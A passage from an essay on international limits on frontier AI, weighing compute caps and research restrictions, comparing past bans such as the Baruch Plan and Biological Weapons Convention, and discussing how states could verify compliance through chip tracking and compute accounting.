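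The margin must be large. If the length of tasks that systems can manage doubles every four to seven months, and a developer trains a new generation every six months, each generation will manage tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the last. Under a limit of 40 hours, the developer would have to stop at between 14 and 22 hours to be reasonably sure that the next generation would comply. Existing tests are not precise enough for this, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

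Testing during training could reduce the margin, because inspectors could examine intermediate versions and halt the run. But they would still have to know which abilities and combinations of abilities to look for.

The Future Society brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. Some pointed out that companies already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement will look like an arbitrary line through continuous progress (The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*). An arbitrary limit can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works because drivers know what it is, even though there is nothing special about that number. But the people who set speed limits have seen many crashes at different speeds, and governments lack comparable evidence about AI self-improvement.

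### Limits on training compute

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in detail how states could ban superintelligence. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and believe that superintelligence would plausibly lead to human extinction if companies built it on the current path. Their draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China.

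They would rather limit capabilities directly, but before a developer trains a new system, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. The developer can estimate compute in advance, so compute serves as a substitute.

| Training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and planned compute, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
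| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The coalition could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as work on medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, partly because many are public and nobody could recall them. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much stronger.

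The lower limit is meant to spare hobbyists and small laboratories. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, chips common in AI data centres, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They set the upper limit below the level at which they expected systems to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and left some room for error. A compute cap gives inspectors a number they can check, but that number may be wrong because the danger point is still uncertain.

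The cap also leaves out some sources of capability. The draft counts only operations that change a model's parameters, the internal values set by training, so it excludes the compute a model uses to work through a problem before answering. Bengio and colleagues found that this compute is a growing source of improvement. A model that complied with the cap could become more capable after training if people gave it better tools or more time to work through problems.

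If an existing model were dangerous, a cap on new training would not address the threat. Scher and colleagues accept that states would then also have to control how people run models, which would require more intrusive checks. In August 2025, they thought existing systems were probably not capable enough to require this. Governments would have to reassess that before signing, because the systems of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

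### How a fixed compute cap loses force

Even a compute cap set at exactly the right level would become too loose over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, put the historical improvement at a factor of about three per year.

At that rate, one year after the cap took effect, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a system that would originally have needed 3 × 10^24. After four years, the gain would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81-fold. The second column of figures shows the gains at twice that rate.

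| Years after the cap takes effect | What 10^24 FLOP is worth if efficiency triples each year | What it is worth if efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The sixfold rate is an assumption, included to show how much the result depends on an uncertain number. Doubling the annual rate makes the four-year result 16 times as large. The threefold rate is a historical average, and progress has been uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate.

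A cap might also change how quickly developers find more efficient methods. It would give them a stronger reason to look, since they could no longer simply use more chips. But it would also rule out many of the large experiments they use to discover and test such methods. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

States could respond by lowering the cap every year. To hold capability constant for four years at the threefold rate, they would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The 16 chips that the draft allows anyone to own without monitoring could perform that many operations in nine days. At the sixfold rate, the cap would have to fall to about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which the same chips could perform in less than 14 hours. States would eventually have to extend enforcement to ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps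 impossible.

So the main benefit of a low cap is extra time. Setting the cap ten times lower delays a given capability by about 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. The delay may be well worth having if scientists use it to locate the danger point or learn to control more capable systems.

### Limits on research

The other way to preserve a compute cap is to slow the search for better methods. The draft agreement restricts four kinds of research:

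- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train;
- methods of spreading training across many sites, which would let developers avoid monitored facilities or evade the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. A prohibition would also cover funding, teaching or publishing the work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

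If such rules cut the annual improvement from 3 times to 1.3 times, 10^24 FLOP after four years would achieve only as much as about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, instead of 8.1 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

It may be harder to tell which research is dangerous. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, presented it as a better method of machine translation, and a regulator could easily have classed it as an application. A ban broad enough to catch the next such idea would also cover a great deal of harmless work, while a narrow one would probably miss it. No agreement can make people forget a method they have already read about. Scher and colleagues also worry that entirely different approaches to AI might need far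 less compute, and their agreement would not be robust against these.

There are also strong objections in principle to restricting research. Open publication is how scientists find each other's mistakes, and a government could abuse the power to decide what computer scientists may teach. Restrictions might also slow research on safety, since people often learn how to control a system by studying how training shapes it. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They defend it here only because limiting compute or algorithms alone would let capabilities keep rising through advances in the other.

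This argument is sound if states want to hold capabilities down for decades. For an agreement meant to last two or three years, a compute cap with a generous margin might be enough without most of the research restrictions, and governments would accept it much more easily.

### Too low or too high

A limit that is too low denies people benefits without making them safer, and one that is too high lets developers build a dangerous system while complying with it.

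In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. GPT-3, its more capable successor, came out the following year. In hindsight, an international ban on models at the level of GPT-3 would probably have been a mistake. It would have blocked years of useful products, and models at that level turned out to be manageable. OpenAI's caution was still reasonable given the evidence it had at the time.

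A mistake like that would have done harm beyond the lost products. Governments and the public would have had good reason to doubt the next warning, which might have been correct. A needlessly strict limit also helps anyone in government who wants to leave the agreement make their case, because the benefits their country is missing are easier to see than the catastrophe it may have avoided.

The uneventful years since GPT-3 are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each new generation of AI carried a 2% risk of catastrophe, there would still be an 82% chance of getting through ten generations unharmed. People who had warned about every generation would then look foolish, even though they had estimated the risk correctly.

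The main argument for a low limit is that states can raise it if it proves too strict, but they may be unable to undo the harm done under a limit that was too loose. Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes a limit harder to enforce, because chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities.

How much benefit states should give up by limiting AI depends partly on how they use the time they gain. Suppose the next generation of AI would bring benefits worth 1 unit a year and carry a 2% risk of catastrophe. A five-year ban forgoes 5 units. If five years of safety research would remove the risk entirely, the ban is worthwhile as long as a catastrophe would do more than 250 units of harm, equal to 250 years of those benefits. If the research would only halve the risk, the threshold rises to 500 units. If the research would achieve nothing, the ban mostly postpones the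 same 2% risk.

The case against a low limit is that it may never become law, or may not last. A limit that no government accepts prevents nothing, and one that only cautious governments accept could let the least cautious take the lead. A strict limit that collapses after a few years could also be dangerous if members had kept building chips, since each could then immediately train a much larger system. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition restrict chip production for this reason.

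A limit close to what developers have already built seems the most defensible compromise. States would keep the benefits they have and give up only future ones, whose value is more speculative. They would also have some evidence that systems at this level are survivable, which they lack for anything stronger. That evidence is imperfect, because people may find new ways to use existing systems, but it is better than a guess. The limit becomes less cautious with every year that governments delay, because developers will have built more capable systems by then.

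### Who should have to prove what

Often the evidence will not show whether a system is safe, and the outcome will depend on who has the burden of proof. For example, METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Suppose an agreement had banned systems with a time horizon above 20 hours. OpenAI could not prove that the model complied, because the true figure could be as high as 40 hours, and a regulator could not prove a violation, because it could be as low as 5. The burden of proof alone would decide whether the model was legal, as it would for any limit between 5 and 40 hours.

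The IDAIS participants want to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the red lines. Developers know their systems best, profit from them and can produce evidence that outsiders cannot. They also have little reason to look for dangers if uncertainty works in their favour. The article on the OECD's website compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator must show that the chance of an accident is extremely low before starting a reactor. Regulators don't relax that standard for an operator that hasn't yet worked out how to meet it.

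Scher and colleagues go further in their draft, under which the coalition assumes that a developer who breaks the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. The draft uses this presumption because it defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that ability.

Opponents argue first that it is hard to prove something will never happen. The OECD article concedes that developers of current language models "probably" cannot show that their systems will stay within a red line. If so, a modest-sounding rule against self-replication, combined with a strict burden of proof, would ban almost every frontier system in use. Supporters may welcome this, but they should defend it openly as a ban on frontier AI. The public would be entitled to ask what it was giving up, since people also die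 when a useful medical system is delayed. A costly approval process would also favour the largest companies, which can best afford the lawyers and testers.

Rival states can also exploit the burden of proof, whichever side bears it. Under the draft agreement, an American inspector could block a Chinese training run by declaring the evidence insufficient, and a Chinese inspector could do the same to an American one. Either might do so to protect a commercial lead. If the accuser had to prove a violation instead, a state could protect a dangerous project by withholding the evidence. Agreeing on a standard of proof before anyone knows whose system it will affect would reduce both problems.

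Mandatory testing is a more modest step, which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for in September 2026 (Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Tests would give governments more evidence, but an agreement would still need a rule for inconclusive results. Without one, developers could keep building while experts argued about the results.

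The burden of proof can differ between systems. The rules could require a regulator to show that a small training run is dangerous before intervening, but require the developer of a system near the limit to show that it is safe, to a standard the developer could realistically meet with good evidence. Scher and colleagues' draft has a stricter version, in which no evidence can justify a training run above 10^24 FLOP unless the coalition has made an exception.

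## What earlier bans on immature technologies show

Governments have tried before to restrain a technology while its uses or dangers were still uncertain. Supporters of early limits on AI hope states can agree before their armies and industries depend on it. Sceptics reply that states give up only technologies they do not value. Four attempts since the Second World War allow a rough test of both views.

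| Attempt | What states would give up | Who would check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National control of dangerous atomic work | An international authority that ran the plants itself | States never adopted it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making, storing or acquiring germ and toxin weapons | Nobody, though states could complain to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
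| Environmental modification convention (ENMOD), 1977 | Large changes to the environment as a weapon | A committee of experts, if a member asked for one | Members last met in 1992 |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people | Nobody | No army is known to have blinded soldiers on a large scale |

### The Baruch Plan and the question of who goes first

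By 1946 it was clear what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but not how soon a second country would have one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how far American estimates differed. Two senior science advisers warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, while a later war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

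Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, since inspectors who knew less than a bomb-maker might not recognise a bomb project.

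This design would have made inspection simpler. Under an ordinary ban, inspectors have to work out whether a reactor is for electricity or for weapons. If only the authority may run dangerous plants, any such plant in other hands is what Baruch called "an unambiguous danger signal" (Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946)). He admitted that the line between dangerous and safe activities was "not hard and fast", and proposed that the authority keep re-examining it.

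The American report on which Baruch based his plan proposed giving countries "denatured" nuclear fuel that they could not use in bombs, but this turned out to be technically impossible. The planners also thought uranium was rare enough for one authority to control the world's supply. By the 1950s, prospectors had found too much of it for that to be workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). The authority would therefore have lost its main means of control within about a decade, even if every state had cooperated.

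The two governments disagreed most sharply about the order of events. Baruch proposed that the authority start by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an "adequate" system of control was working and punishments were in place. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. He suggested that "other measures" to ensure compliance could follow (quoted in Pilat, 1988, *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*).

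Whichever came first, disarmament or inspection, one side would be exposed. If the Americans destroyed their bombs first, they could not know whether the Soviet Union was building its own, and they would lose the weapon they relied on to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. If the Soviet Union admitted inspectors first, it would reveal its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs to drop on them. The Soviet Union had some reason to fear such an attack, because several American generals favoured preventive war. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that his government was asking the Soviet Union to show the only two cards it held, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

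The risks also differed in how easily a state could reverse them. A state that destroyed its bombs would still know how to make more, whereas it could not take back the location of its mines once a rival had learned it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the Soviet survey a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have collected the information and then abandoned the process while losing little.

American officials had considered ways to reduce this problem. A State Department plan of December 1945 allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. The report behind Baruch's plan proposed spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no state would have all the facilities if the system collapsed. Baruch instead spent much of his effort on abolishing the Security Council veto over punishments. His critics, including Wallace and the journalist Walter Lippmann,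 thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act anyway, even by going to war.

On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (New York Herald Tribune, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*). The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI.

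The talks broke down over sequence, but a better sequence would probably not have saved them. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies in November 1946, but Holloway sees no sign in this that he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. On the American side, Baruch and his team supported international control only if it required no substantial compromise from the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail.

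*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, instead blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and describes the power they surrender in arms control as largely symbolic. That seems wrong about 1946, when the Soviet Union would have handed over a list of targets and the United States would have given up its main deterrent.

### A ban that one side ignored

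When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, they knew that germs could kill on a huge scale, but not how well armies could aim them or contain the results. The United States had run a biological weapons programme since the Second World War, and its trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could infect people across very large areas. President Richard Nixon nevertheless renounced the weapons in November 1969, two and a half years before the treaty, and warned of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

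Nixon could give up germ weapons because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons also offered poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States, so it was better off if no country had them than if they spread.

The treaty bans developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This protects medicine, but the same culture can be legal or illegal depending on why it is grown. The treaty provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. The United States had little reason to insist on stronger terms, because it had decided to give up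 the weapons whatever others did.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it and then broke it. In the early 1970s, its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines and vaccines, and used it to develop weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

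The Soviet Union cheated partly because the technology changed. Scientists first transferred genes between organisms in the laboratory in 1972 and 1973, just as states were signing the treaty, and Soviet biologists persuaded their leaders that genetic engineering would produce much better weapons. The Soviets also mistrusted the Americans. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. The Americans had stopped, but the treaty gave them no way to prove it.

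The Biological Weapons Convention failed to hold states to what they had promised, but it was more successful as a norm. It had 183 members by 2020, and no government openly claims a right to have biological weapons. The norm probably discourages some countries from starting a programme, though it did not stop the Soviet programme, the most important one of the 1970s.

### Rainmaking

ENMOD is the clearest example of a ban on a technology that nobody was sure worked. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and flood enemy supply routes. Reade's *Perception-vs-Reality* (2024) dates this project, called Popeye, to 1966–1972. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it increased rainfall by up to 30%. Scientists called that figure a guess, because nobody could separate the extra rain from the monsoon's normal variation (Medic in the Green Time, *Operation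 Popeye*, 2015).

After newspapers exposed the project, the US Senate called in July 1973 for a treaty banning any use of environmental modification as a weapon and any research directed towards it. The American and Soviet governments began talks and submitted identical drafts in August 1975. Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, writes that the negotiations moved quickly because the two powers agreed on the treaty's purpose and could use the Biological Weapons Convention as a model. The treaty opened for signature in May 1977 and took effect in October 1978.

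By then the convention covered much less than the Senate had asked for. Members promise not to use environmental modification against each other if its effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, or about a season. The convention lacks the research ban that the Senate wanted, and its central promise mentions only use, although Vöneky describes it as a ban on development too. Some states tried and failed to remove the threshold words, both during the negotiations and at later conferences (UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, from the UN's disarmament office).

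Members can ask for a committee of experts to examine a suspicious activity, or complain to the Security Council. Like the scientists who argued about Popeye, the experts would have trouble showing that cloud seeding caused a wet season, and without that they could not show that it had widespread effects. A rule that depends on the size of an effect is hard to enforce when scientists can't measure it. A capability limit would have the same problem if testers could not agree on a model's score.

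The great powers gave up very little by renouncing the technique. According to an account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, such methods did not play "a major role in military planning" at the time. The United States had already renounced the hostile use of climate modification in July 1972, even if it later proved feasible, and the Senate later approved the treaty by 98 votes to none. Members then lost interest, and when the UN Secretary-General proposed a third review conference in 2013, fewer than ten of the treaty's 78 members wanted one.

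The weather weapons that ENMOD banned may sound like science fiction, but the American air force had taken rainmaking seriously enough to spend several years on secret flights. If somebody now found a reliable way to steer storms, most major military powers would already have promised not to use it on one another. They might break that promise, but negotiating it after the discovery would be harder.

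### Lasers that blind

By the early 1990s, several armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and engineers knew that a portable laser could permanently blind a person at long range. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian rules in war, had started holding expert meetings on the subject in 1989. There had been no battlefield catastrophe at that stage, but the US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser for use against optical equipment, and a Chinese state company had advertised a laser weapon that could damage eyes.

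The United States had opposed a ban, but changed its policy in September 1995. States adopted the protocol the following month, and the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser. The protocol, which took effect in 1998, prohibits using lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unaided eyes, or transferring them to anyone. It does not prohibit developing, making or storing them, and it does not provide for inspections.

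Armies also kept the lasers they wanted most. The protocol allows blindness as an incidental effect of a legitimate use, including an attack on optical equipment. A laser meant to destroy a tank's sights can be legal even if it blinds the gunner, so a weapon's legality can depend on its designer's stated purpose. The protocol also permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which states have since developed.

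An army gains only a little from blinding the enemy's troops and loses a great deal if the enemy can blind its own. Pilots are expensive to train and depend on their eyes, so the United States, which had more pilots than any other country, had good reason to keep blinding weapons from spreading. This explains the ban better than the fact that soldiers had cheaper ways to disable an enemy, because two countries had still thought the weapons worth spending money on.

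### Whether it helps to be early

The four cases suggest that being early is not what matters most. If it were, the Baruch Plan should have had the best chance, since only the United States had the bomb and its stockpile was tiny. Zaidi and Dafoe put it at 13 weapons as late as the end of 1947. But neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up the bomb. The United States did give up its germ weapons, even though it had been developing them for more than 25 years, which should have made them among the hardest to give up.

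Military value explains the outcomes better. On this view, early bans succeed only where military value is low. The great powers rejected control of the technology they wanted most, and accepted weak rules on rainmaking and blinding lasers, which they wanted much less. The biological case fits because the country that saw little military use for the weapons kept its promise, while the one that expected a great deal from them cheated. Pilat makes a similar argument about the agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union joined between 1959 and 1968, such as those on Antarctica and outer space, which he considers peripheral to their rivalry.

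This rule has two problems. The first is that it can become circular. If we infer that a weapon had little value from the fact that states gave it up, no case could count against the rule. We need evidence of the weapon's value from before the ban, and that evidence fits the rule less well. The United States had tested germ weapons successfully, used rainmaking in a war and nearly put a laser into production, so all three had some value to it.

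The other is that "value" can mean two things. A government may want a weapon if it alone has it, and still prefer that nobody has it. This was probably the American position on germ weapons and blinding lasers, and it is also that of a state in a trust dilemma. So the sceptics' rule is too strong. States can give up a weapon they value if they value their rivals' restraint more, but they need some assurance that the restraint is real. The biological convention had no way to provide that assurance, and in 1946 neither side could get it without making itself vulnerable. The ABM Treaty is a partial exception to the sceptics' rule, since it limited defences that both countries were building, though the two were by then close to nuclear parity.

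Timing probably still matters in a narrower way. A ban on blinding lasers would have been harder to agree on once armies had bought thousands and trained soldiers to use them. Antarctica may have stayed peripheral to the Cold War partly because states agreed to keep weapons out before anyone had built a base worth defending. Four cases are too few to settle this, especially since the comparison leaves out many technologies that states never tried to ban.

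### How AI compares

The three treaties that took effect restricted hostile purposes and left the underlying technology alone. Biologists still grow dangerous germs, meteorologists still seed clouds and surgeons still use lasers. In AI terms, these treaties are closer to red lines than to capability limits. Only the Baruch Plan tried to take the capability itself out of national control, and it failed. Supporters of an AI capability limit therefore cannot cite the other three as straightforward precedents.

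The plan's drafters also had an easier task in one respect, because atomic energy had hardly any commercial value in 1946. People hoped for cheap electricity and new medicines, but no industry depended on them yet. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, AI is already a major economic technology. Companies and governments all over the world use it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares AI's risks with those of nuclear and biological weapons, but compares the costs of restraint with those of environmental protection, where states give up income in the short term. None of the four cases here combined a danger that great with an economic sacrifice that large.

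When a technology has civilian uses, a ban on it requires giving up more and is easier to evade. Biopreparat could hide its weapons work because a vaccine factory and a germ-weapon factory need much of the same equipment and many of the same people. Similarly, an AI company that trains a model to find software flaws for its customers has most of what it needs to attack other people's systems. The biological convention prohibits work based on its purpose, which would at least have given inspectors something to look for, had there been any. A capability limit applies whatever the purpose, which makes violations easier to define but also rules out the exemption for peaceful work that made the convention acceptable to industry and scientists.

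AI is also changing much faster. ENMOD's negotiations were quick by diplomatic standards, yet more than five years passed between the Senate's resolution and the treaty taking effect. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, it would double between nine and fifteen times in that period. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years, whereas Finke puts China's models only about seven months behind America's. A smaller gap could make a fair exchange easier to find than it was for Baruch and Gromyko, who were negotiating between a country with bombs and one without. But it also gives negotiators much less time before the situation changes.

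Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an order because the government owned it. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a president who wanted to stop them would need legal authority over firms with shareholders, customers and lobbyists. Baruch faced an early form of this problem. He softened the original report by leaving uranium mining and refining to private industry, perhaps to protect business from international ownership. On the other hand, a government that restrains a company gives up a weapons programme only if it relied on that company for weapons. Some governments may therefore find it easier to limit private AI developers than to close their own laboratories.

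AI's military value is the hardest problem for supporters of a limit to answer. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, additional warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable plateau for AI and think a better system may always bring an advantage. If the sceptics are right about the earlier cases, the great powers will agree to ban marginal uses of AI but refuse to limit the systems they care about.

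A capability limit might pass even the sceptics' test if governments came to believe that nobody could control AI systems beyond the danger point. Such systems would not be much use as weapons, so governments would be giving up something they did not want. Nixon rejected germ weapons partly because their effects might be impossible to control. But American officials in 1969 had decades of research and field trials behind that judgment. Governments would have to reach the same judgment about AI systems that nobody has built, while the systems just short of the danger point might be the most valuable they had ever had.

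## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

After the United States gave up germ weapons, it had no way to prove this to the Soviet Union. Inspections could have helped, but states have usually refused to let rivals inspect them, even when they had nothing to hide. A limit on AI would have to overcome the same reluctance.

### Why honest states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors see too much. Someone who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Arms races are usually explained by each state's fear that the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state that is keeping an agreement could prove it by allowing inspections.

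In one model, a state might arm and another monitors it. Inspections must make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, but they must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement.

A made-up example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 3 units if it cheats successfully and loses 2 if it is caught. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least 60%. Suppose also that any inspections that catch more than 70% of violations would expose too many of its secrets. The two sides can then agree on inspections that catch between 60% and 70%. If the gain from cheating rises to 5 units, the chance of detection has to be at least 71%, and no level of inspection is acceptable to both.

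Iraq under Saddam Hussein had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took this obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

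In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but backed away when it realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. A narrower plan made the 1987 treaty possible. The Americans asked for access to only one missile factory and designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

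States can also check compliance without inspectors if they can see enough from outside. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. The same governments failed to limit military aircraft, partly because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. AI chips are more like aircraft factories than battleships, since the same chips can train a banned system or run a permitted one.

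Governments may exaggerate the danger of inspections. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. With AI, however, the danger is easy to understand, because a spy in a data centre might steal the model itself, which a spy in a missile factory can't do with a missile. The spy could copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the spy's government could then run the model.

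Coe and Vaynman's model also gives supporters of AI limits a reason for hope. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and the inspections would never need to be perfect. The closer engineers can get to such inspections, the less an agreement depends on how much a state could gain by cheating.

### Finding and declaring the chips

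To check a compute cap, inspectors would first need to know where the AI chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips instead of looking for suspicious buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it from there. Chips already in use are harder to track, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record.

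The owners of large data centres would declare where their chips were and how many they had. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and check the serial numbers of a random sample. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

In a centre that declared 100,000 chips, even 1% would be 1,000 chips. The cap of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement equals roughly 270,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, so 1,000 of them could reach it in 11 days. Inspectors who came once a month could therefore miss an entire run, so Scher and Thiergart also suggest security cameras and joint control of the exits, which have precedents in nuclear treaties.

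A list of data centres could give an enemy a list of targets, much as a survey of Soviet uranium would have done in 1946. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union later told each other where their nuclear bases were, and describes the location of chips as much less sensitive than what the chips are doing.

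### Confirming what the chips are doing

The simplest way to show that a chip isn't training a banned system is to switch it off. That would also stop all its useful work, so governments would probably accept it only in an emergency or for a short transition.

Inspectors could use compute accounting, which works like a financial audit. The owner declares every job the chips have done, and the inspectors check that these jobs account for nearly all the computing the chips could have done. If too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a banned training run, the owner has complied.

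A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take less than 4% of those hours, so inspectors enforcing a cap at that level would have to account for more than 96% of the centre's activity. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, a banned run would need about 27 million chip-hours, and a centre that hid 4% of its activity would take almost eight years to finish one.

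A higher cap is therefore much easier to check, though it may also allow more dangerous systems. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear weapons. An agreement that allows a country 100 warheads needs less monitoring than one that allows none, because a few hidden warheads matter less if the country already has 100.

Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months could do about 16 times the computing that the draft agreement allows in one training run. Checks that work well at that scale could therefore miss violations of the draft's cap.

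Inspectors also need to know whether a declared job took place. In a digital version of the missile sensor, they could repeat randomly chosen parts of the job on separate computers and compare the results. Both sides would have to trust those computers. The inspecting state would supply and operate them so that the inspected state couldn't tamper with the results. The inspected state would control everything that left the building and might let out only a "yes" or "no" on compliance.

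Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea for the near term is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, which doesn't require inspectors to read any code. Chips training a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers take up very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer text questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

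Inspectors would mostly watch network equipment, which reveals far less than the model does. But the slow connections would hinder legitimate services that produce images or video, and researchers might find training methods that require less communication. If they did, Scher and Thiergart don't claim that this check would remain reliable.

### Searching for undeclared sites

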